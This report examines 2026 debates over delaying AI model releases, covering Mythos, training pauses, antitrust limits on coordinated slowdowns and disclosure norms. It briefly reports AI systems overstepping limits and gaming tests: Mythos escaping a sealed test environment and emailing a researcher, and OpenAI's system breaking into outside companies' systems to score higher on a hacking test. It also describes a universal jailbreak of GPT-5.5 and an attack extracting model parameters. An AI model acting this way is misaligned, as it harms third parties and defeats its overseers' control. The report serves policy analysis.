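This follows the logic of the assurance game, where each side benefits from waiting only if the other waits too. But a conditional promise reassures rivals only if they can tell when the condition is met. OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's release, which everyone can see. Anthropic's condition depends on its own view of whether it leads, and a company that does not want to stop can find a measure by which it is second.

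### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic says it had a new class of model that same February. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers found them. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reports roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase.

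| 2026 | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|
| February | has its first Mythos-class models and keeps them in-house | |
| 7 April | announces Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations | |
| 30 April | | British government testers find OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general sale, nearly as good at hacking |
| early June | widens Glasswing to roughly 200 organisations | |
| 9 June | releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to everyone, with safeguards | |
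| October | reports that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matches Mythos at exploits | |

The public therefore waited about four months from the time Anthropic had such a model, and 63 days from the announcement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the wait in an October post on X, which Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. He listed it among nine decisions that had hurt the company commercially, and wrote that Anthropic had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

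### How long the head start lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared that estimate with results from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI had built a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten and beat Mythos on a range of smaller exercises. AISI published the GPT-5.5 results 23 days after Anthropic's announcement.

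Ten attempts are too few to rank two models this close. Anthropic regained some of its lead when AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally able, chance alone would produce a gap that wide more than a third of the time. The later version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before, which is better evidence of a lead.

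OpenAI had not rushed to exploit Anthropic's restraint, since it must have started work on its next model long before it could have known that Anthropic would hold Mythos back. A week after the Mythos announcement, Big Technology was already describing that model, then codenamed Spud, as a new base model, and OpenAI's president had recently given an interview about it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that AISI regards hacking skill as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision, so a company can develop it without aiming to. An agreement between the companies could have governed who got to use GPT-5.5's hacking ability, but it could hardly have kept the model from acquiring it.

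OpenAI and Anthropic differed less on public access than the headlines suggested. The security expert Bruce Schneier stressed that anyone could buy GPT-5.5 in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026). But OpenAI had put strict limits on the public version and gave a more permissive one only to vetted defenders, through its Trusted Access programme. Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement in June. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, the public version, filters screen for requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has some of the filters switched off and went to Glasswing partners. So OpenAI was selling a filtered model to the public at least six weeks before Anthropic did.

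The companies disagreed about when filters are good enough. AISI's testers needed about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got malicious hacking requests past its safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of outside testing produced none for Fable 5, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Different people ran the two tests under different conditions, so the numbers are not directly comparable. They do suggest that the companies might usefully have agreed in the spring on how much expert attack a filter must withstand before the public gets the model behind it. Without such a standard, the company quicker to release decides when attackers can start trying to get past the filters.

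Holding back a model protects for less time when rivals catch up sooner. By the first section's formula, a two-month hold protects for about 1.8 months if rivals would need a year on average, but for less than 0.9 months if they would need only one. Anthropic planned around its own estimate of how long rivals would take. OpenAI's timing was closer to the one-month case, though its filters kept out some attackers. The estimate was more accurate for China. Anthropic judged that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploits about six months after the announcement. Z.AI staff helped write the framework on open-weight risk described earlier.

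### What defenders did in the time

Some partners moved quickly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported in April that one Firefox release fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos. The announcement also alerted organisations that had no access. Big Technology mentions reports that the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned large banks about the new risks. Anthropic wrote in June that its models had helped Glasswing's members secure critical software.

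Finding flaws proved faster than fixing them. A flaw remains dangerous until its maintainer writes a fix and users install it, and at the April announcement Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Twenty-three days is a short time for the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software, and even 63 days would not be enough to fix that many flaws.

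The number of defenders with access was also small. Help Net Security quotes Chris Boehm, an executive at the security company Zero Networks, as saying that a capability "barely moves the needle" for the industry when only 200 organisations have it. Boehm wanted wide access so that defenders could work at the attackers' speed, and he thought Anthropic's June release was partly about being first to market. A vendor of security products naturally favours more tools for defenders, but his point is consistent with Commey's model, in which a delay can hold back defenders for longer than it holds back capable attackers.

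Anthropic did not entirely control how fast it could widen access to Mythos. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of April that the White House had urged the company, on national security grounds, not to give the model to more organisations. Meanwhile, OpenAI was helping federal agencies, state governments and allied countries sign up for its own programme. The two companies had similar tools but vetted defenders separately. A single check of identity and purpose, valid for both models, would have put more defenders to work in the same weeks.

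### Was the danger publicity?

The old suspicion about GPT-2 came back at once. Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way of signalling "most powerful", and whether talk of danger might hide a shortage of the computing power needed to offer the model to the public. The document Anthropic published with the model included a vivid account of how Mythos had escaped from a sealed test environment, and how a researcher eating a sandwich in a park learned of this from an unexpected email sent by the model.

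Independent tests are better evidence than anecdotes of what Claude Mythos Preview can do. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. On a 32-step network attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AISI designed these tests itself. Nobody had comparable evidence about GPT-2 in 2019, when the public had to rely mostly on OpenAI's statements and some sample text.

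AISI noted that its simulations had no human defenders watching the network and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. It could therefore say that Mythos was able to attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in, but not whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Schneier on Security also cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well at finding flaws when its user gave it more help. If attackers with some expertise already had such a tool, Mythos mainly added to what less skilled people could do.

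So the ability was real, and in early April it was well ahead of anything on public sale. Anthropic may have waited because the model was dangerous, because it was too expensive to offer widely, or both. The June models cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, as one would expect if the expense of computing had been part of the problem. The filters were also ready by then, and Anthropic gave them as the reason for the timing. A June release therefore fits both explanations. The outside evidence supports Anthropic's account of the risk but does not rule out a commercial reason for the delay.

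### The November 2026 delay

Until the summer of 2026, companies had mostly held back finished models, but then they began to pause training. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports Altman as saying that OpenAI had to pause its training after its system broke into outside companies' systems, on its own initiative, to score higher on a hacking test. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one involving Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Both companies were responding to accidents, and each had reason to stop regardless of what its competitors did.

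On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined legislation and steps that Anthropic was taking alone. This followed a September call for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge quantities of text, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It did so to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how well they act on the intentions of the people responsible for them. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported, and it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next.

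Anthropic explained what the delay was for. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These measures don't show how much safer the next model will be, but disclosing them gives outsiders more information than an unexplained pause would.

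The dates are harder to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and nobody will see the day training starts. It adds that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in the prospectus for its public share sale, which listed a postponement of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. The later announcement came 11 days after the shares began trading. The early disclosure makes the essay look less like news, but a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even the post's sceptical author believes that some date did move.

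The pause also may not have delayed any training. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post about the essay, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent the following weeks refining it anyway. Another replied that such a public statement would invite a whistleblower if it were a cover for racing ahead. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who are better placed than a whistleblower to settle the question. They could compare the planned and actual training dates and publish only whether the pause was real, which would give rivals a reason to believe it without revealing Anthropic's plans.

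### How much the delay buys

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the course of AI development, estimated that the pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

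The pause delays Anthropic's schedule for one model by six weeks, but it delays the date when the world reaches a dangerous level of ability by two to three days, because most of what determines that date continues during the pause. Anthropic's researchers still run smaller experiments and improve their methods, so the run that begins in January can be better than the one it replaces. Rival companies also keep training. A company can therefore give up a meaningful part of its lead while the world gains less than a tenth of the time the company lost.

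| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

By the group's estimates, the less publicised 14-day rule would have more effect than the pretraining delay if Anthropic kept it up for as long as AI was speeding up its own development. The wait would apply to every model, so its effects would add up, while the training run would be postponed only once. The estimates are medians of wide distributions, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement. They are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

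### Whether rivals gained

Anthropic paused training in the summer. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, by September, so it might seem to have gained from its rival's caution.

The timing is poor evidence of that. OpenAI had also paused training that summer, and a model released in September was in preparation well before then. Anthropic kept releasing models too, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The delay that Amodei announced applies to the generation after these, so any setback to Anthropic should begin to show in 2027.

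Investors' reaction was unclear. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but Tech Trenches notes that a major index provider was adding the stock that same day, which obliged some funds to buy it. The pause on general release is more likely to cause an early loss, because customers notice a product they cannot buy sooner than a training run that has not started. Anthropic has said only that the pause will end when its filters against misuse are good enough. In the meantime, a rival with a comparable model and a lower standard for its filters could win those customers, as OpenAI had the chance to do in the spring.

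## The 2026 attempt to agree on a common delay, and antitrust law

When OpenAI and Anthropic held models back, each bore the commercial cost alone. Rivals could avoid this by delaying together, and in September 2026 the heads of several companies publicly supported slowing down. But American antitrust law forbids competitors to limit competition among themselves, with no general exception for good causes.

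### Why rivals may not simply agree to wait

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts interpret as a ban on unreasonable restraints. Agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or limit output are illegal per se, meaning automatically, whatever the parties intended. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

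A pact to delay model releases looks a lot like a restriction on output. Customers keep paying for the older model, and no company has to worry that a rival will win them over with a better one. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that if a court decided a pact's only purpose was to slow development, a safety argument would be unlikely to save it. A judge would take a very different view of an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company set its own timetable.

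Even under the rule of reason, AI companies would have to argue that their delay helped competition, for instance by producing a model that cautious customers would trust enough to buy. Arguing that the delay made the world safer would not be enough. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the Court held that a defence cannot rest on the premise that competition itself is unreasonable.

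Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to delaying papers. Nobody sells preprints, so two university groups that agreed on an embargo would hardly be restraining trade. Companies run more risk, because a published training method can help a smaller firm build a competing product, and an agreement among leading companies to stop publishing such methods would keep that firm behind. A court would probably weigh the effects of such an agreement rather than condemn it automatically.

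### The call to slow down

By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, and said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one laboratory from slowing alone. They were describing the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

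On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan to limit the rate of AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into outside companies' systems in July. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months, and thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Each company would first admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic promised to do so whatever others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. In Holland & Knight's reading, one possible limit is a checkpoint at which a model that could break into computer systems at a given success rate would have to pass set safety tests before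 its developer trained it further or released it.

Amodei knew that the second step was legally difficult. He wanted the government to mediate between the laboratories or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support the same day but committed to little. Altman agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan, and the lawyer Miller (2026) says the three men backed "variations" on it. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work. The day after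 that, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, making subscriptions worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and seek an injunction and triple damages.

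Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not say that the danger is invented, and their lead lawyer has said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies govern its safety.

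The weak point in the plaintiffs' case is proving that the companies made an agreement. Executives who say publicly that the industry should slow down have not promised each other anything, and none of them named a date or a speed. Embedded evaluators do not in themselves delay a release. The plaintiffs' loss is also hard to see, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after they filed. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more, because several weeks of private talks could have produced something more definite, and the plaintiffs can ask the court to make the companies disclose what was said.

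The case has so far been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to split off from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In the latest reported ruling, which *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) covered on 16 November, the judge refused to let the company separate. The ruling does not decide whether anyone broke the law.

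The suit may discourage caution whatever its outcome. Some laboratories would delay publication if they trusted their rivals to do the same, but they need a way to tell each other this, and company lawyers now have a reason to advise against such contact.

### The government's answer

The Trump administration did not want a slowdown. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the president called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that incumbents were building defences against new competitors. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by early October the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad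 exemption. That went further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and promised a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares his remarks with those of Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced competition law under the previous administration and also saw no need for an exemption. Opposition to the waiver has therefore come from officials in both parties' administrations.

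On 29 September Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide the other two layers of control. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes part of its message as "police yourselves".

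No company promised a delay, and the president's signature would not have protected companies from antitrust liability if they had. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up prices. The Supreme Court held that the officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it.

### What the companies could lawfully agree

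The routes below run roughly from the least permissive to the most.

| Route | Agreed date for a paper | Agreed date for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory acts alone | no, each sets its own | no, each sets its own |
| Sharing safety information | no, but a warning may persuade others to wait | no |
| Standards bodies and the Frontier Model Forum | perhaps, for a shared safety finding | no, but common conditions for release |
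| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | yes, for joint research | no, for models that members build separately |
| Government-ordered wait | doubtful | yes |
| Exemption passed by Congress | yes, if Congress includes it | yes, if Congress includes it |

A company can delay its own model for as long as it likes and publish its reasons. It can also announce conditions, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their safety policies, if it sets them independently of its competitors. If the Buist plaintiffs win on public statements alone, companies will have less freedom to announce even these conditions.

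Companies can tell each other about dangers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, the same reasoning could cover flaws in models, incident reports and defensive techniques, but talks about release timing carry more antitrust risk. One laboratory could therefore warn the others that a method helps attackers, and each could decide independently to hold back its paper. For more certainty, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Such letters and policy statements may persuade a court but do not bind it, and would not have prevented a private suit like Buist.

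The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already provides a channel for such warnings. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and in March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. OpenAI had nothing like it when it tried to find out who was copying GPT-2. The Forum or a standards body could also write the common test for filters that OpenAI and Anthropic lacked in the spring. Each company would release its model once it passed, so the standard would set the condition for release but not the date. Courts usually judge standards by their effects and look for signs that large firms wrote them to shut out small ones.

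The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research ventures. Courts must judge a venture under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government is liable only for actual damages. But the Act does not cover agreements that restrict what members do with products they developed outside the venture, so Holland & Knight calls the protection partial. For example, three laboratories that jointly studied a dangerous ability could decide together when to publish the results, but could not use the venture to fix release dates for their own models.

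A government order avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same order have made no agreement with each other. The United States can issue one quickly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic said models already on the market carried the same risk. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the approach as volatile. An order aimed at one company also gives its rivals an opening. The 60- to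 90-day wait in Amodei's proposed legislation would avoid this by applying to all frontier developers. The government would find it harder to delay papers, because American export rules largely exempt published research and the constitutional protection of speech makes it very difficult to stop publication in advance.

Only Congress can grant a true exemption, and it could write one that lets rivals agree to hold a model or a paper until a certain date. One precedent dates from the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers that coordinated under a government-sponsored agreement had a statutory defence against antitrust claims. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have resisted the idea of an exemption for AI.

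### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed design for a common delay was published three years before the 2026 dispute. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, September 2023) proposes testing every frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and the other developers are told of the failure and pause work on similar models. During the pause, the developer finds out what went wrong and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold.

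Under the pause, developers would also stop publishing research related to the dangerous capability, so that others could not quickly reproduce it, and would restrict access to similar models already in use. The access requirement would prevent participants from releasing open-weight frontier models at all.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the mildest, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. This is lawful, but a single developer that carries on could cause severe harm. In the second, developers sign a contract with penalties, which is the sort of agreement that Section 1 targets. Alaga and Schuett favour a third version, in which every company hires the same auditor, who tests all the models and tells everyone when to stop and when to resume. Eventually they would like the law to require pauses, which would remove the antitrust problem but take time.

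The auditor would solve only part of the problem, by letting companies learn of a failed test without exchanging sensitive information. American courts can still find a conspiracy among competitors that deal only with a common middleman, if each joins on the understanding that the others will too. A company would have little reason to accept the auditor's pauses without that understanding. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, imagine that separate agreements with a third party would avoid the problem, but that seems optimistic.

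They are more persuasive about abuse. They want transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers because a leading company could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors. They don't say which models count as "similar" or which research counts as "related", and a company's lawyers would want to know both before it signed.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Many of Amodei's critics think a slowdown would mainly benefit the companies asking for it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would crush newcomers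 that cannot afford to comply. It adds that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

Open-weight developers have a particular grievance. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that fail independent tests, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a company that relies on releasing open weights would have to change its business or not develop frontier models.

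Amodei replies that regulation should cover every frontier company in the United States, including unwilling ones. This answers part of the charge, because a limit on the fastest laboratories gives slower ones time to catch up, and Anthropic would bear as much of the burden as anyone. Alaga and Schuett also stress that the great majority of models are nowhere near the frontier and that releasing them openly is often valuable. Testing rules are a bigger worry because their cost falls hardest on small firms, though much depends on how high the threshold for applying them is. Amodei did not help his case by writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The phrase fairly describes why waiting together is easier than waiting alone, but a plaintiff could just as easily read it as describing a cartel.

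The administration objects for a different reason. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that an approval agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the American motor-vehicle offices known for long queues, and would handicap the United States against China. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. This answers the concern about queues better than the one about China, because aircraft makers and drug companies seldom face a rival whose government lets it skip the tests.

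### Laboratories outside the United States

An American agreement or order to wait does not bind a laboratory in Beijing or Paris. Like American antitrust law, Article 101 of the EU's treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Chinese state media treated the September proposal as hostile. Amodei had tied pacing to preserving America's lead, and China Daily wrote that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". Amodei applauded one limited step that the White House announced that month, a hotline between the American and Chinese governments for reporting AI incidents.

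In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that fears of China catching up during a pause were overblown, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build large language models. That argument looks weaker now, given how soon GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos. If outsiders need six months on average, as Z.AI roughly did, the first section's formula implies that a six-month wait by every American laboratory would give about 3.8 months of protection, and a 12-month wait about 5.2.

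## Reporting security flaws in AI systems: who waits and who publishes first

Computer security already has an accepted way for competitors to keep flaws quiet until an agreed date. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a security flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after a set period. This raises fewer antitrust problems than an agreement over model releases, because the parties agree only on when to describe a flaw and continue to sell and improve their products.

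### From private report to publication

The finder writes to the product's maker with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the flaw. If the maker does not answer, or if many products share the flaw, the finder can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports to the affected companies.

A maker's time to fix a flaw starts when the finder reports it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software made by Google and others, gives makers 90 days, and many other finders use the same period. The CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45 days. When the period ends, the finder publishes whether or not a fix exists, so a maker gains nothing by stalling. If the maker releases a fix in time, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days so that users can install it. The maker's public notice then names the finder.

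The timetable changes if others learn of the flaw before it is fixed. Project Zero cuts the period to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. If another researcher publishes first, secrecy no longer protects much, so the maker releases whatever fix or advice it has, and the original finder is free to publish too. The finder is no longer first in public, but the maker has a dated report and can confirm what the finder told it and when. A laboratory that withholds a research result without telling anyone has no outside party to confirm when it had the result.

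### Meltdown and Spectre

The best-known long embargo covered Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the design of most modern processors that let one program read data belonging to another. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Teams at Graz University of Technology and the German company Cyberus Technology later found Meltdown independently, and the cryptographer Paul Kocher and several academic colleagues independently found Spectre.

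Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have expired on 30 August. Processors are hard to repair after sale, and operating system makers had to rewrite basic parts of their software to work around the flaws, so the companies and researchers agreed to wait until 9 January 2018. The teams that had found the flaws separately all kept to the embargo. It helped that they had all reported to the same few chip makers, who could tell later teams that others had already found the flaws. It also helped that the public announcement credited every team.

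The secret got out through the repair work. Volunteers and company engineers develop the Linux operating system on public mailing lists, where outsiders noticed a large, urgent and poorly explained change to how it handles memory. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote on one of the lists that AMD's chips did not need the change, and gave a reason that hinted at the flaw. The technology site The Register published the outline of the story on 2 January, and the companies and researchers released their findings the next day, 216 days into a planned 222-day embargo.

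The companies had not told smaller cloud providers or the American government's computer emergency team about the problem, so both learned of it from the news when the secrecy ended early. Some of the first fixes were faulty, and Intel had to withdraw one that made computers restart unexpectedly.

The embargo achieved most of its purpose, but it depended on a small group of makers, a workable fix, and agreement among the finders that it was a flaw. Partnership on AI's *What Responsible AI Can Learn From the Race to Fix Meltdown* (2021) presented the episode as a lesson for AI research. Three years later, two teams of AI researchers found the same weakness in commercial language models but disagreed about whether it was a flaw.

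### March 2024: one flaw, two papers

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that a paying customer could recover a small piece of a closed model through its interface. For two of OpenAI's older models, they obtained an entire layer for under $20. For GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, they recovered a measure of its internal size that OpenAI had never published. OpenAI had given them permission for the tests.

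Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently reached much the same result in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The table combines the dates in both papers with the timeline in a blog post by Carlini's team.

| Date | Carlini's team and the companies | Finlayson's team |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | the team notices the underlying idea but sees no use for it | |
| October 2023 | realises that it works on commercial models | |
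| November 2023 | builds a working demonstration | |
| December 2023 | notifies the companies privately | |
| 1–19 February 2024 | | collects data from GPT-3.5 |
| by 3 March | Google, then OpenAI, restricts its interface | |
| 11 March | posts its paper | |
| 14 March | | posts its paper |

Carlini's team gave the companies the standard 90 days. OpenAI made its change on 3 March, after that period had ended, so the team must have sent its notices in the first days of December. It then waited about 14 weeks to publish the weakness. Finlayson's team was collecting its data two months into that wait and finished on 19 February. If it had posted its findings that day, the weakness would have been public 13 days before OpenAI limited it.

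The embargo protected the method until both companies had responded, but it protected the size of GPT-3.5 for only three more days. Carlini's team had agreed to OpenAI's request not to publish the size, confirmed privately with OpenAI that its figure was right, and destroyed the data. Finlayson's team had made no such promise and published an estimate. The estimate rested partly on a guess about what sizes developers usually choose, and nobody confirmed it.

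Carlini's team treated the weakness as a vulnerability. It notified every provider it knew to be exposed and sent advance copies of the paper even to companies on whose models it could not fully verify the attack. It argued for publishing afterwards because the weakness exists whether or not anyone reports it, and because a second team had found it so soon, which suggested that attackers would too. Finlayson's team thought the ability to learn such facts was better seen as a feature, since customers could use it to detect when a provider had silently changed the model they were paying for, or to check which model a company was really selling them. It also argued that knowing a model's size would not let a competitor copy the model or improve its own, and concluded that providers did not need to change their interfaces.

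This is a mild form of the unilateralist's curse. The team that saw less harm decided when the number became public, and it may well have been right about the harm. Carlini's team also saw no immediate practical consequences from the piece it had recovered. Both teams acted reasonably given their own views, but a researcher who thinks they have found a useful feature has no reason to write to a company's security address. OpenAI therefore could not introduce the teams to each other, whereas Intel was able to make such introductions in 2017.

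### Where AI flaws differ from software flaws

A software maker can usually repair a flaw once it understands it, but Google and OpenAI made this attack more expensive without making it impossible. They stopped customers from combining two features of their interfaces in the way the attack used. According to Carlini's team, the attack is about ten times cheaper when both features work together. Finlayson's team thought this protection was insufficient because it relied on the remaining methods being slow, and the team had found a faster one. The more thorough remedies both papers discuss would either remove a feature that customers legitimately use or change the model's design. OpenAI emailed some customers about the partial fix but did not announce it, and at least one independent developer learned of it when working code failed.

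Jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's safeguards, are even harder to fix permanently. A company can block one wording, but attackers can often use the same method to produce another, and if the model's weights are open, the old version stays in circulation. A 90-day wait before publication gives developers time to train better safeguards into their next model but does little for users of the current one.

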